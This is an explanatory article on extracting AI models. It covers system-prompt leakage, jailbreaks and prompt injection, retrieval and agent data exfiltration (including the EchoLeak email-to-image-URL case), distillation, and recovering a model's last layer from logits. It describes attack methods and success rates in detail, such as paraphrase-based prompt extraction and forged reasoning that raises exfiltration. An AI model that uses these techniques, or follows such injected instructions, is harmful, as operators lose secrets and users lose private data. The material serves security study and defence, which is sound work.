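# Extracting a Competitor's AI Model Through Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection: Methods, Law and Defences

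## What can a competitor take from a deployed AI model?

Model extraction means learning the contents of an AI model, or reproducing its behaviour, by sending it queries and studying the answers. The term covers both getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and collecting millions of answers to train a rival model. It mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that sell such models usually keep them on their own servers and sell access through a chat window or an API, which lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers.

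A competitor can buy access to a deployed model like any other customer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with an account can query the finished model and pay only for the queries. People who wanted a company's technology once had to break into its network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says this is "no longer required" for models sold as a service, because an ordinary API account is enough to attempt to copy selected abilities. How much a competitor can take depends on which part of the system it wants.

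### How a deployed system answers a query

Before a customer's question reaches the model, the operator's software builds a longer text around it. The text begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which set the product's role, tone and limits and which users normally don't see. OpenEvidence (2025), a company that runs an AI reference service for doctors, gave a simple example in a lawsuit against a competitor. A shop instructs its chatbot to provide order status and tracking information for whatever order number follows. The customer types "Order No. 555", the software inserts those words after the instruction, and the model receives the whole as a single command.

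Many business products add documents to the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of files for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, gives the example of a financial assistant. When the user asks about a company's operating cash flow, the system fetches the quarterly results and gives them to the model along with the system prompt and the conversation so far. Some products also connect the model to tools. The model writes a command that runs a calculation or searches a database, and the result goes into the context for the next step. Engineers call a system that works in such a loop an agent.

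The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, then turn the context into logits, which are scores for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, called a reasoning trace, which operators often hide or show only in summary. Filters may check the user's text before it reaches the model and the model's text before it reaches the customer. These filters are often language models themselves, and NIST warns that they can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

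Products built on language models send instructions, documents and the customer's words to the model through one channel, and NIST traces many of their vulnerabilities to this. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison dangerous. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt. The objection seems right, because a database programmer can prevent the attack by sending commands and data separately. The operator of a language model can only label the parts of the prompt and train the model to respect the labels, which it does most of the time.

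### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its training or rules forbid, such as answering a question it would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection is text that an AI system follows as an instruction against its operator's wishes. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it is in a document, web page or email that the system reads. An attacker using indirect injection doesn't need an account, only the ability to alter something the system will later read. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user. For example, NIST describes an email assistant that reads a planted message and forwards private mail to the attacker.

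The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" overlap. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that many people use it when they mean jailbreaking. He says prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with a stranger's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). NIST uses a separate term, prompt extraction, for attempts to obtain the system prompt.

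Lawyers use the term "prompt injection" more loosely than researchers do. OpenEvidence's complaint applies it to a series of attempts to get its system prompt, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) does the same when describing a later OpenEvidence suit against another competitor, Doximity. Another firm, Steptoe, uses "prompt injection" to mean making a model reveal its instructions, and contrasts it with "model extraction", meaning training a new model on the answers. A researcher would call the goal in these lawsuits prompt extraction and would describe the method separately, as an injection, a jailbreak or a plain request. Several of the inputs that OpenEvidence lists are plain requests for the prompt, some of them added to a medical question. The word "injection" in a complaint is therefore not evidence that somebody defeated a technical barrier.

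"Model extraction" also has more than one meaning. NIST uses it only for learning a model's architecture and parameters. Google's analysts use it for collecting a model's answers to train another model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to extracting abilities, parameters, training data and prompts. This broad sense is convenient here because this section covers everything a competitor might take.

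### What is worth taking

**The system prompt** is the easiest thing to go after, since an ordinary account gives an attacker all the access needed. Its value is disputed. OpenEvidence calls its prompt one of its "crown jewels" and says that such prompts distil knowledge of the market, of users and of competitors' gaps. NIST allows that prompts can be "commercial secrets" where they draw on real technical or domain expertise. But OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, tells developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to consider the system prompt a secret, and never to put passwords or other credentials in it. They disagree partly because OpenEvidence and NIST are discussing commercial worth, while OWASP is discussing what an engineer can safely rely on. A competent rival could easily rewrite a few lines on tone and scope, but taking a long prompt with worked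 examples, refined over months against real users, would save that rival some labour.

**Connected data** can be worth far more, because it may include customer files, internal documents or licensed content. OpenEvidence, for example, sells itself to doctors largely on the fresh medical literature its system retrieves. A user can sometimes get such material just by asking. NIST notes that a system meant to summarise a PDF or a database in general terms may reproduce the text or rows verbatim. The user can get only what the system can fetch for their account, so the damage depends on how carefully the operator has set permissions. An attacker who wants data the system fetches for someone else generally has to plant an indirect injection where that person's assistant will read it.

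A competitor can extract fragments of **training data** because models memorise some of the text they learn from. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that recover such text at scale through publicly accessible interfaces, and others that work better when the attacker can compare several versions of a model. These leaks are a privacy problem for people whose details appear in them, but they are less useful to a competitor, which cannot choose what comes out. Scattered passages are a poor substitute for a curated dataset, though they may show which sources the developer used.

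**The weights** let anyone who has them run the model without paying its owner or obeying its rules. Zhao and colleagues judge it impractical to recover all the weights through queries when a model has billions of parameters. The best public result that NIST cites against commercial language models recovered a single layer and the model's internal width. Even partial recovery depends on how much information the API exposes. Some APIs return probabilities along with the text or let customers adjust the scores of individual tokens, and both features give an attacker more information than text alone.

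**Reasoning traces** are valuable for training a student model because they show how to solve a problem as well as the answer. Many developers hide them for this reason. To get them, a competitor needs an ordinary account and a way to make the model write out what the operator meant to withhold. Google's analysts identified one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to force full traces out of Gemini, and they report that their systems recognised it in real time and protected the traces.

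**Abilities**, such as writing software or operating tools, account for most of the money spent on training. Every good answer demonstrates them. A rival can copy them with the same access as any paying customer, but must use that access heavily.

### Taking text and copying behaviour

The items on this list are extracted in two different ways. A system prompt, a connected document or a hidden trace is text that exists in the system or that the system writes while it works. The attacker has to get that text into an answer, and one successful attempt may be enough. OpenEvidence alleges "dozens" of attempts to extract its prompt.

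An ability is not stored as text anywhere, so no answer can contain it. A rival has to reconstruct it from examples, and the usual method is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). With the consent of the teacher's owner this is routine. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI sells customers tools for the purpose. Without consent the technique is the same. Zhao and colleagues describe it in three steps: write queries $x_1, \dots, x_N$, record the target model's answers $M(x_i)$, and train a new model $M'$ to make the total discrepancy

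$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

as small as possible, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's. Nothing in this formula requires any of the queries to be a trick. What it does require is a large $N$ and queries that cover the skill in question. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accused three Chinese laboratories of copying in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That averages out at fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and Anthropic concedes that a typical prompt may look benign on its own.

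The resulting student model only approximates the original, but that may be enough for a competitor. According to a White House memorandum on such campaigns, reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less.

Distillation and system prompt extraction call for different defences. A filter that keeps the system prompt out of answers does nothing against distillation, which uses answers the operator meant to give. Limiting each customer to a few hundred queries a day would badly hamper distillation but hardly affect someone trying to extract a system prompt.

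Jailbreaks and prompt injections play a supporting part in copying a model. They are mainly used to improve the training material by exposing reasoning that the operator hides, as in the Gemini campaign, where attackers used such a trick at scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House memorandum also accuses foreign actors of jailbreaking models to "expose proprietary information". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* covers an advisory in which American agencies allege that the Chinese company MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product. But a distiller can often obtain reasoning without such tricks. Anthropic describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind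 a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces new text of the same kind as a reasoning trace without revealing the hidden trace itself.

### Insiders, intruders and ordinary testing

Theft by employees and network intrusion are older ways to obtain AI companies' secrets. In 2024, American prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. Either method can yield complete weights, source code and whole datasets, which queries cannot, and developers have built insider-threat programmes and network security to prevent both. CNAS points out that distillation bypasses these protections because it never touches the weights. Press coverage tends to blur the distinction between intrusion and querying. The Washington Examiner describes the actors in the White House memorandum as "cracking into" American networks, while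 Axios reports that the same document describes querying through proxy accounts. Companies also use the language of crime. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) calls model extraction "a type of corporate espionage", and Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's talk of intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded".

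Benchmarking is at the other end. A company runs a competitor's product through a set of test questions to see how its own compares. The industry accepts this, and so does OpenEvidence, whose complaint likens it to a soda maker buying a competitor's drink and tasting it. By the same analogy, extracting the system prompt is sneaking into the factory for the recipe. The analogy works well enough for prompts but poorly for distillation, because a distiller also only asks the product questions. In a separate suit against a company called Veracity-Health, OpenEvidence alleges that the defendants put "over 600 carefully-tailored questions" to its system to build a product that mimics it. Six hundred questions is also an ordinary size for a benchmark. The operator's logs would look much the same in both cases, because the difference is whether the rival scored the answers or trained on them, and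 that happens on the rival's own computers.

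## How does a model come to reveal its hidden instructions and connected data?

A language model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text from which it generates every answer. The operator can't withhold the prompt and still have the model follow it, so the prompt stays secret only if the model has been trained not to repeat it.

### One stream of tokens

The labels on the context mark each part as the system prompt, the user's message, earlier conversation or the output of a tool. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes the intended ranking as

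$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool},$$

which means that the source further to the left should win when two instructions conflict. But the labels are tokens too, and the model receives them in the same sequence as everything else. Developers have to teach the ranking by training the model on conversations in which instructions conflict and the answer obeys the higher one. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, call it "a training objective and a behavioral expectation, not an architectural guarantee".

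Database programmers separate instructions from data, but this is harder to do for a language model, partly because the same words can be data in one conversation and an instruction in another. For example, a request inside an email is something to report if the user asks for a summary, but it may be something to carry out if the user asks the assistant to deal with the email.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models process the labels internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the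 reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words, so the style of the text had more effect than its label. In a related experiment, they planted forged reasoning in users' messages to get models to comply with harmful requests. Rewording the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

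That explains attacks in which text imitates a more trusted source. Many people who extract a system prompt don't imitate anyone, and for them an account by Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, fits better. It concerns attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model chooses the next one. In successful attacks, the weight on the line forbidding disclosure fell over the first part of the answer, while the weight on the attacker's request rose. The model computes a raw score $s_i$ for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights:

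$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. A token that scores 2 higher than another gets about 7.4 times the weight. Tokens in the attacker's request tend to score slightly higher because they match what the model is currently writing, so they get much more weight.

### How people get a prompt out

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 28 extraction techniques by the weakness they exploit. Structural techniques put the request in a form that the model's refusal training may not have covered, such as a translation or formatting task. Persuasive techniques, such as claiming authority or offering something in return, exploit the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to keep the prompt secret. Attackers can spread either kind over several messages, starting with requests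 that are easy to grant. They can also infer the prompt from how the product behaves, without getting the model to disclose it.

Most successful extractions use ordinary requests. Zheng and colleagues report that 33 of the 41 models they tested described their instructions after a single request. In Serpa and colleagues' experiments, about four in five successes came from asking the model to translate, paraphrase or reformat its instructions. These requests were also among the first they tried, so the share doesn't prove that such requests work best. It does suggest that many models handle a request to rewrite a text differently from a request to disclose it.

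### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

By 2023, users were posting what they took to be the hidden prompts of Bing Chat and GitHub's Copilot Chat, but outsiders could rarely check them. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, built a test in which they knew the right answer. They drew 853 prompts from three collections, gave them to 11 models as secrets, and sent up to 105 requests for each. Five of the requests were handwritten and GPT-4 produced the rest by paraphrase. An extraction counted as an approximate match if

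$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p, g)|}{|p|} \geq 0.9,$$

where $p$ is the secret prompt, $g$ is the attacker's guess, and LCS is the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order. Averaged over the three collections, the success rate ran from 67.9% for Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95.2% for the largest Llama 2 model. GPT-4 gave up 86.0% of its prompts, at a cost of less than a dollar each. None of these prompts told the model to keep anything secret, so the rates show how models behaved when nobody had tried to stop them.

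A real attacker can't check an extracted prompt against the true one, and a model can invent plausible instructions. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an invented prompt would change from one attempt to the next. They trained a second model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of each was genuine, based on how well it agreed with others from the same target. For most target models, more than 90% of the extractions it rated highly were correct. They also tried commercial products. Extractions from Claude 3 in several languages agreed with one another and largely matched an already public version of the prompt, with three sentences missing and one added. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic had probably edited the prompt in the meantime.

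Repeated extraction attempts can agree without recovering a real prompt. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts scored at least 0.7 for consistency, and by that measure they succeeded on all 41 models. Yet 11 of the models named the wrong company as their developer, and 68% of the recovered texts contained little beyond a basic identity and generic advice to be helpful and harmless. A customer who calls a model through an API normally supplies the system prompt, so some of these models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. They may have been describing habits learned in training, which would also produce consistent answers. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, where no published prompt exists, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

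Comparing the extracted prompt with an independent copy gives better evidence. xAI has published the prompt of its Grok chatbot, and the version that Zheng and colleagues extracted scored 0.89 for similarity to it. The prompt they extracted from Claude Code scored 0.94 against a copy that others had recovered by taking the software apart. But these scores measure similarity of meaning, so two differently worded prompts on the same subject can also score well. Serpa and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a random string of 16 letters and digits in each model's prompt and counting only exact reproductions. There are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ such strings, so a model that writes the right one has copied it.

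### What current models give up

In autumn 2026, Serpa and colleagues tested 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models from many companies. The prompt ordered each model never to reveal a secret string in any form. An AI agent running on the inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a researcher steering it, then tried to extract the string. It succeeded with 296 of the 346 usable models (86%) and failed with 50. The other 17 models were unreachable or unsuitable.

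The newest models from the leading American companies did much better than the average. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 all kept the string secret, while some slightly older models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, leaked it. The researcher and the agent kept trying techniques on the models that had not yet leaked the string, and got one more capture in about 2,700 conversations. This looks like progress in training, but the test measured only whether a model leaked the exact string. A single leak counted as failure, the string had no meaning that might have made a model more careful, and a paraphrase of the surrounding instructions didn't count. A rival mostly wants those instructions, and a model that protects the string may still reveal them.

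Finished products did worse when Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six platforms including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. On each platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked their prompts. About 52% of those that leaked had instructions not to disclose them. The researchers sent each attack ten times. They asked developers to confirm leaks where possible, and otherwise required consistent content in at least seven of the ten answers and the agreement of two reviewers. Many applications on such platforms are small projects, so the rate may not carry over to a company with a security team. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) reported a similar result, with a basic attack extracting the instructions of 80.2% of the customised versions of ChatGPT tested.

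Lower figures often come from tests with a fixed list of attacks. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), only about 2% of the attack prompts worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Attackers who learn from refusals should do better still. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which each model attacked a copy of itself in rounds of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each disclosed three planted secrets and part of the surrounding prompt within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed all three secrets in one answer, but never together with that part of the prompt. Some of the difference may come from how well each model attacks,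 since each was also the attacker.

### How documents leak from a retrieval system

The search software in a retrieval system usually converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the few passages closest to the question. According to *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), an attacker who wants the whole collection must write queries that return passages they don't have yet, and must get the model to reproduce those passages word for word instead of summarising them.

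Retrieved passages become text in the model's context, so getting the model to repeat them resembles prompt extraction. Retrieving most of the store, however, takes many questions. If a store holds 10,000 passages and each question retrieves five, the attacker needs at least 2,000 questions, and more in practice because the results overlap. The attacker also has to vary the questions to reach unfamiliar parts of the store without looking suspicious. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats this balance between yield and stealth as the attacker's central difficulty. A competitor copying a licensed medical library this way would therefore leave far more traces than one taking a system prompt. Some operators paste documents into the prompt itself, so an attacker can extract them without searching a store. Yang and colleagues found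 knowledge-base content, including private documents, in 4.7% of the prompts that leaked.

### How an assistant can send data out

An attacker who wants data that a product fetches only for other people must plant an indirect injection where someone else's assistant will read it. The attack works when the assistant can read private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out.

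Ye and colleagues tested this on agents that had to summarise a web page and had access to a file of secrets. A hidden command to upload the file worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on most models. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. Across 1,000 attempts without forged reasoning, the success rate was higher the more strongly the model's activations represented the page as coming from a more trusted source, ranging from 2% to 70%.

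The risk grows when several agents share the work, because one agent can pass an attacker's instruction to another with more access. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes attacks on systems in which a coordinating agent passes tasks to others, including one that can query a database. Every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked private data under at least one attack. Some leaked data even when the attacker knew nothing about how the database was organised, and its size made little difference. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

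The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal material from Copilot by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) attributes the flaw to Copilot placing outside email in the same context as internal documents. When the employee later asked about a confidential matter, Copilot's search could also retrieve the attacker's email, and the model followed the instructions in it. It wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included the confidential text. The employee's software automatically requested the image, which sent the text to the attacker. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved sites for images,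 but the attack bypassed all three.

The attacker needed no account, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. The attack could reach anything the employee's Copilot could read, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted the product by mid-2024. Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content, and has reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. Keeping those messages out addresses the cause, but it also makes Copilot ignore some relevant mail.

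In 2024 researchers showed that a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's assistant leak data from private channels when a user clicked a malicious link, a case Serpa and colleagues list. EchoLeak, which came later, required no click. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That seems too strong, given the Slack case and because Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a real victim.

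### What is a stolen system prompt worth?

Several companies act as if keeping a system prompt secret matters little. xAI publishes Grok's prompt. Public collections on GitHub hold prompts extracted from Cursor, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. According to two lawyers writing for Law Bulletin Media (2025), the defence in OpenEvidence's suit against Doximity argues that much of the prompt is visible in the product, such as the format of the answers and whether they show sources.

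A company that trains its own model loses little by publishing its prompt, because the model is the expensive part. Many smaller companies rent a model that their rivals can rent too. For them, Zhang and colleagues argue, the prompt may be the most important part of the product, and someone who has it can largely reproduce the product's behaviour. All the leaked prompts Yang and colleagues examined contained the application's core task and operating rules, and 5.1% also described workflows, including how the application calls its tools.

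How well those rules work for a rival who copies them depends partly on the rival's model. *PromptCOS* (2025) cites evidence that carefully optimised prompts often lose more than 30% of their performance on a different model, even when their designers tried to make them portable. It adds that earlier studies of prompt leakage hadn't tested whether stolen prompts transfer between models. A rival can often avoid the loss by renting the same model as the original product. To identify that model, Zhang and colleagues ran the extracted prompt on six candidates and chose the one whose answers most resembled the product's. This identified the correct model for 71.7% of 60 test services.

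The nearest thing to a measurement of what prompts do comes from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, who collected 288,000 answers from four models on eight sets of tasks. For each set they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. They then calculated

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between prompts}}{\text{total variation}},$$

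using a numerical measure of how similar the answers were. The average was 24.4%, after they excluded one set with faulty data. It was 42.9% for school mathematics problems, where a prompt can change how the model sets out its steps, and only 1.7% for multiple-choice questions of general knowledge.

The 24.4% effect is large by the usual conventions in statistics, but it is poor evidence of commercial value. Part of the effect comes from comparing a prompt with one written for a different job. The figure also measures how much a prompt changes the answers, not whether it improves them, and some of the change is probably tone. When Chen and colleagues added one sentence asking for a formal style, the accuracy of their method for recognising a copied prompt fell to near chance on a task with short answers.

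A leaked prompt can also help an attacker who isn't trying to copy the product. It can list the tools the model may call, when the model should refuse and any exceptions, so Zheng and colleagues regard extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks. Some prompts also contain information an attacker can use immediately. Yang and colleagues found access credentials in 1.6% of leaked prompts, including a travel application's key to a paid mapping service.

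A stolen prompt is probably worth most to a competitor when both companies sell similar products on the same rented model and the prompt contains specialist rules that aren't apparent from the product's answers. It is worth much less when the product's advantage comes from the model itself. None of these studies measures the loss by comparing a rival that copied a prompt with one that spent the same time writing its own.

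## Can weights or training data be recovered through the public interface?

Researchers have recovered only one layer of a commercial language model through its API, but they have made several models reproduce long passages of their training data.

### Solving for a model's parameters

Every answer a model gives depends on its weights, so a rival with enough answers can sometimes solve for the weights as unknowns in a set of equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with the much simpler models that Amazon, BigML and others then hosted for customers. One common type, logistic regression, takes a list $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns a probability

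$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each input and $\beta$ is a constant. Rearranging gives

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta,$$

which is a linear equation in the unknown weights. There are $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ random queries are almost always enough to find them all.

The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. Hiding the probabilities and returning only the model's decision didn't prevent copying. For several types of model, the researchers' copies still matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

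### Recovering the last layer of a language model

A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, and most of its calculations aren't linear. The last step is, however. The model condenses the context into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden vector, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits:

$$z = \mathbf{W} g$$

Here $g$ is the hidden vector, $h$ is the model's hidden width, and $\mathbf{W}$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Meta's open model LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to recover $\mathbf{W}$ from commercial models.

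A toy model with five tokens and a hidden width of two shows how. Suppose a rival sends three prompts and puts the five logits for each prompt in a column:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 4 \\ 1 & 3 & 7 \\ 3 & 4 & 11 \\ 3 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 4 \\ 1 & 3 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right side shows $\mathbf{W}$ and the three hidden vectors, which the rival can't see. But it can see that the third column of logits equals the first plus twice the second. Any further prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two columns. A matrix's rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the other chosen ones. Here the rank is two, so the rival knows the hidden width is two.

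The logits also reveal the last layer, except for one ambiguity. The rival can use the first two columns of logits as its own version of $\mathbf{W}$, and assign the hidden vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$ to the three prompts. This reproduces all fifteen logits exactly, although the matrix and the vectors both differ from the real ones. The rival's matrix is the real one multiplied by

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

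For any invertible matrix $G$, $\mathbf{W}g = (\mathbf{W}G)(G^{-1}g)$, so logits alone can't show whether the model uses $\mathbf{W}$ or $\mathbf{W}G$. Modern models narrow the ambiguity by rescaling the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. The rival then knows the layer up to a rotation (Khilar, 2026, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*). Logits can't reveal that rotation, because rotating the matrix and the hidden vectors together leaves every logit unchanged.

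Computers round numbers, so in practice no column is an exact mixture of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and counted how many came before the sharpest drop. For five of six open models, the count was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the count was 757 rather than the nominal 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

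Commercial APIs didn't return complete lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias $B$ pushes an unlikely token $i$ into the top five. If $y_i$ is its reported log-probability and $y_R$ is that of a reference token, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both. By working through the vocabulary a few tokens at a time, the researchers rebuilt the whole list of logits for each prompt.

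With OpenAI's permission, they tested five models that were on sale in January 2024:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

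OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently used the same property to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024).

### What the providers changed

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major models no longer accept the queries it relied on. Some APIs still return probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists up to 20 per token for GPT-4 and Gemini, but none for GPT-5 or Claude. Carlini and colleagues showed that a rival can work out the logits without seeing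 any probabilities if customers can still adjust token scores. The rival raises a token's score until the model picks it, which takes more queries than using probabilities.

Adding random noise to the logits gives little protection if the noise is different each time, because a rival can repeat a prompt and average the noise away. Boyle and colleagues found that about 40 repetitions were enough to weaken the defence, and they propose noise that depends on the prompt and a secret key, so repeating a prompt reveals nothing new.

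Even a short list of scores can leak other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, details that the user hadn't asked about.

### Why the rest of the weights stay hidden

The last layer is a small part of a model. It holds about 131 million weights in LLaMA 7B, roughly 2% of the total, and about 0.4% of the total in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. But learning it reveals the hidden width, which tends to rise with the model's total size, and might help with other attacks.

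They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below, because the calculations there aren't linear. Existing methods for recovering complete networks work only on small, simple ones. These methods typically change an input very slightly and measure the effect, but a language model's inputs are whole tokens, which don't allow such small changes.

Khilar argues that no method can recover much of the next layer, because many different sets of weights produce identical answers. In a toy model with a hidden width of 64, the inputs used only eight dimensions. Weights acting on the other 56 had no effect, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without altering any output. But Khilar designed the toy model to use few of its dimensions, and leaves the question open for realistic models. A competitor also doesn't need the original weights if it can find others that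 give the same answers. Large models are protected today mainly because nobody knows how to find either the original weights or equivalent ones through queries.

### How training data comes out

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. A passage is discoverably memorised if the model continues it correctly when given its real opening. It is extractably memorised if someone without the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it. Earlier studies had found that many models discoverably memorise roughly 1% of their training data.

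Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and searched the training data for exact matches at least 50 tokens long. Between about 0.2% and 1.4% of the output was memorised. When they prompted ChatGPT the same way, the figure was 0.02%. ChatGPT had been trained further, a process usually called alignment, to act as a helpful assistant and refuse some requests. For a closely related OpenAI model without the chat training, the figure was at least 0.85%, which suggested that ChatGPT had memorised similar material but rarely output it.

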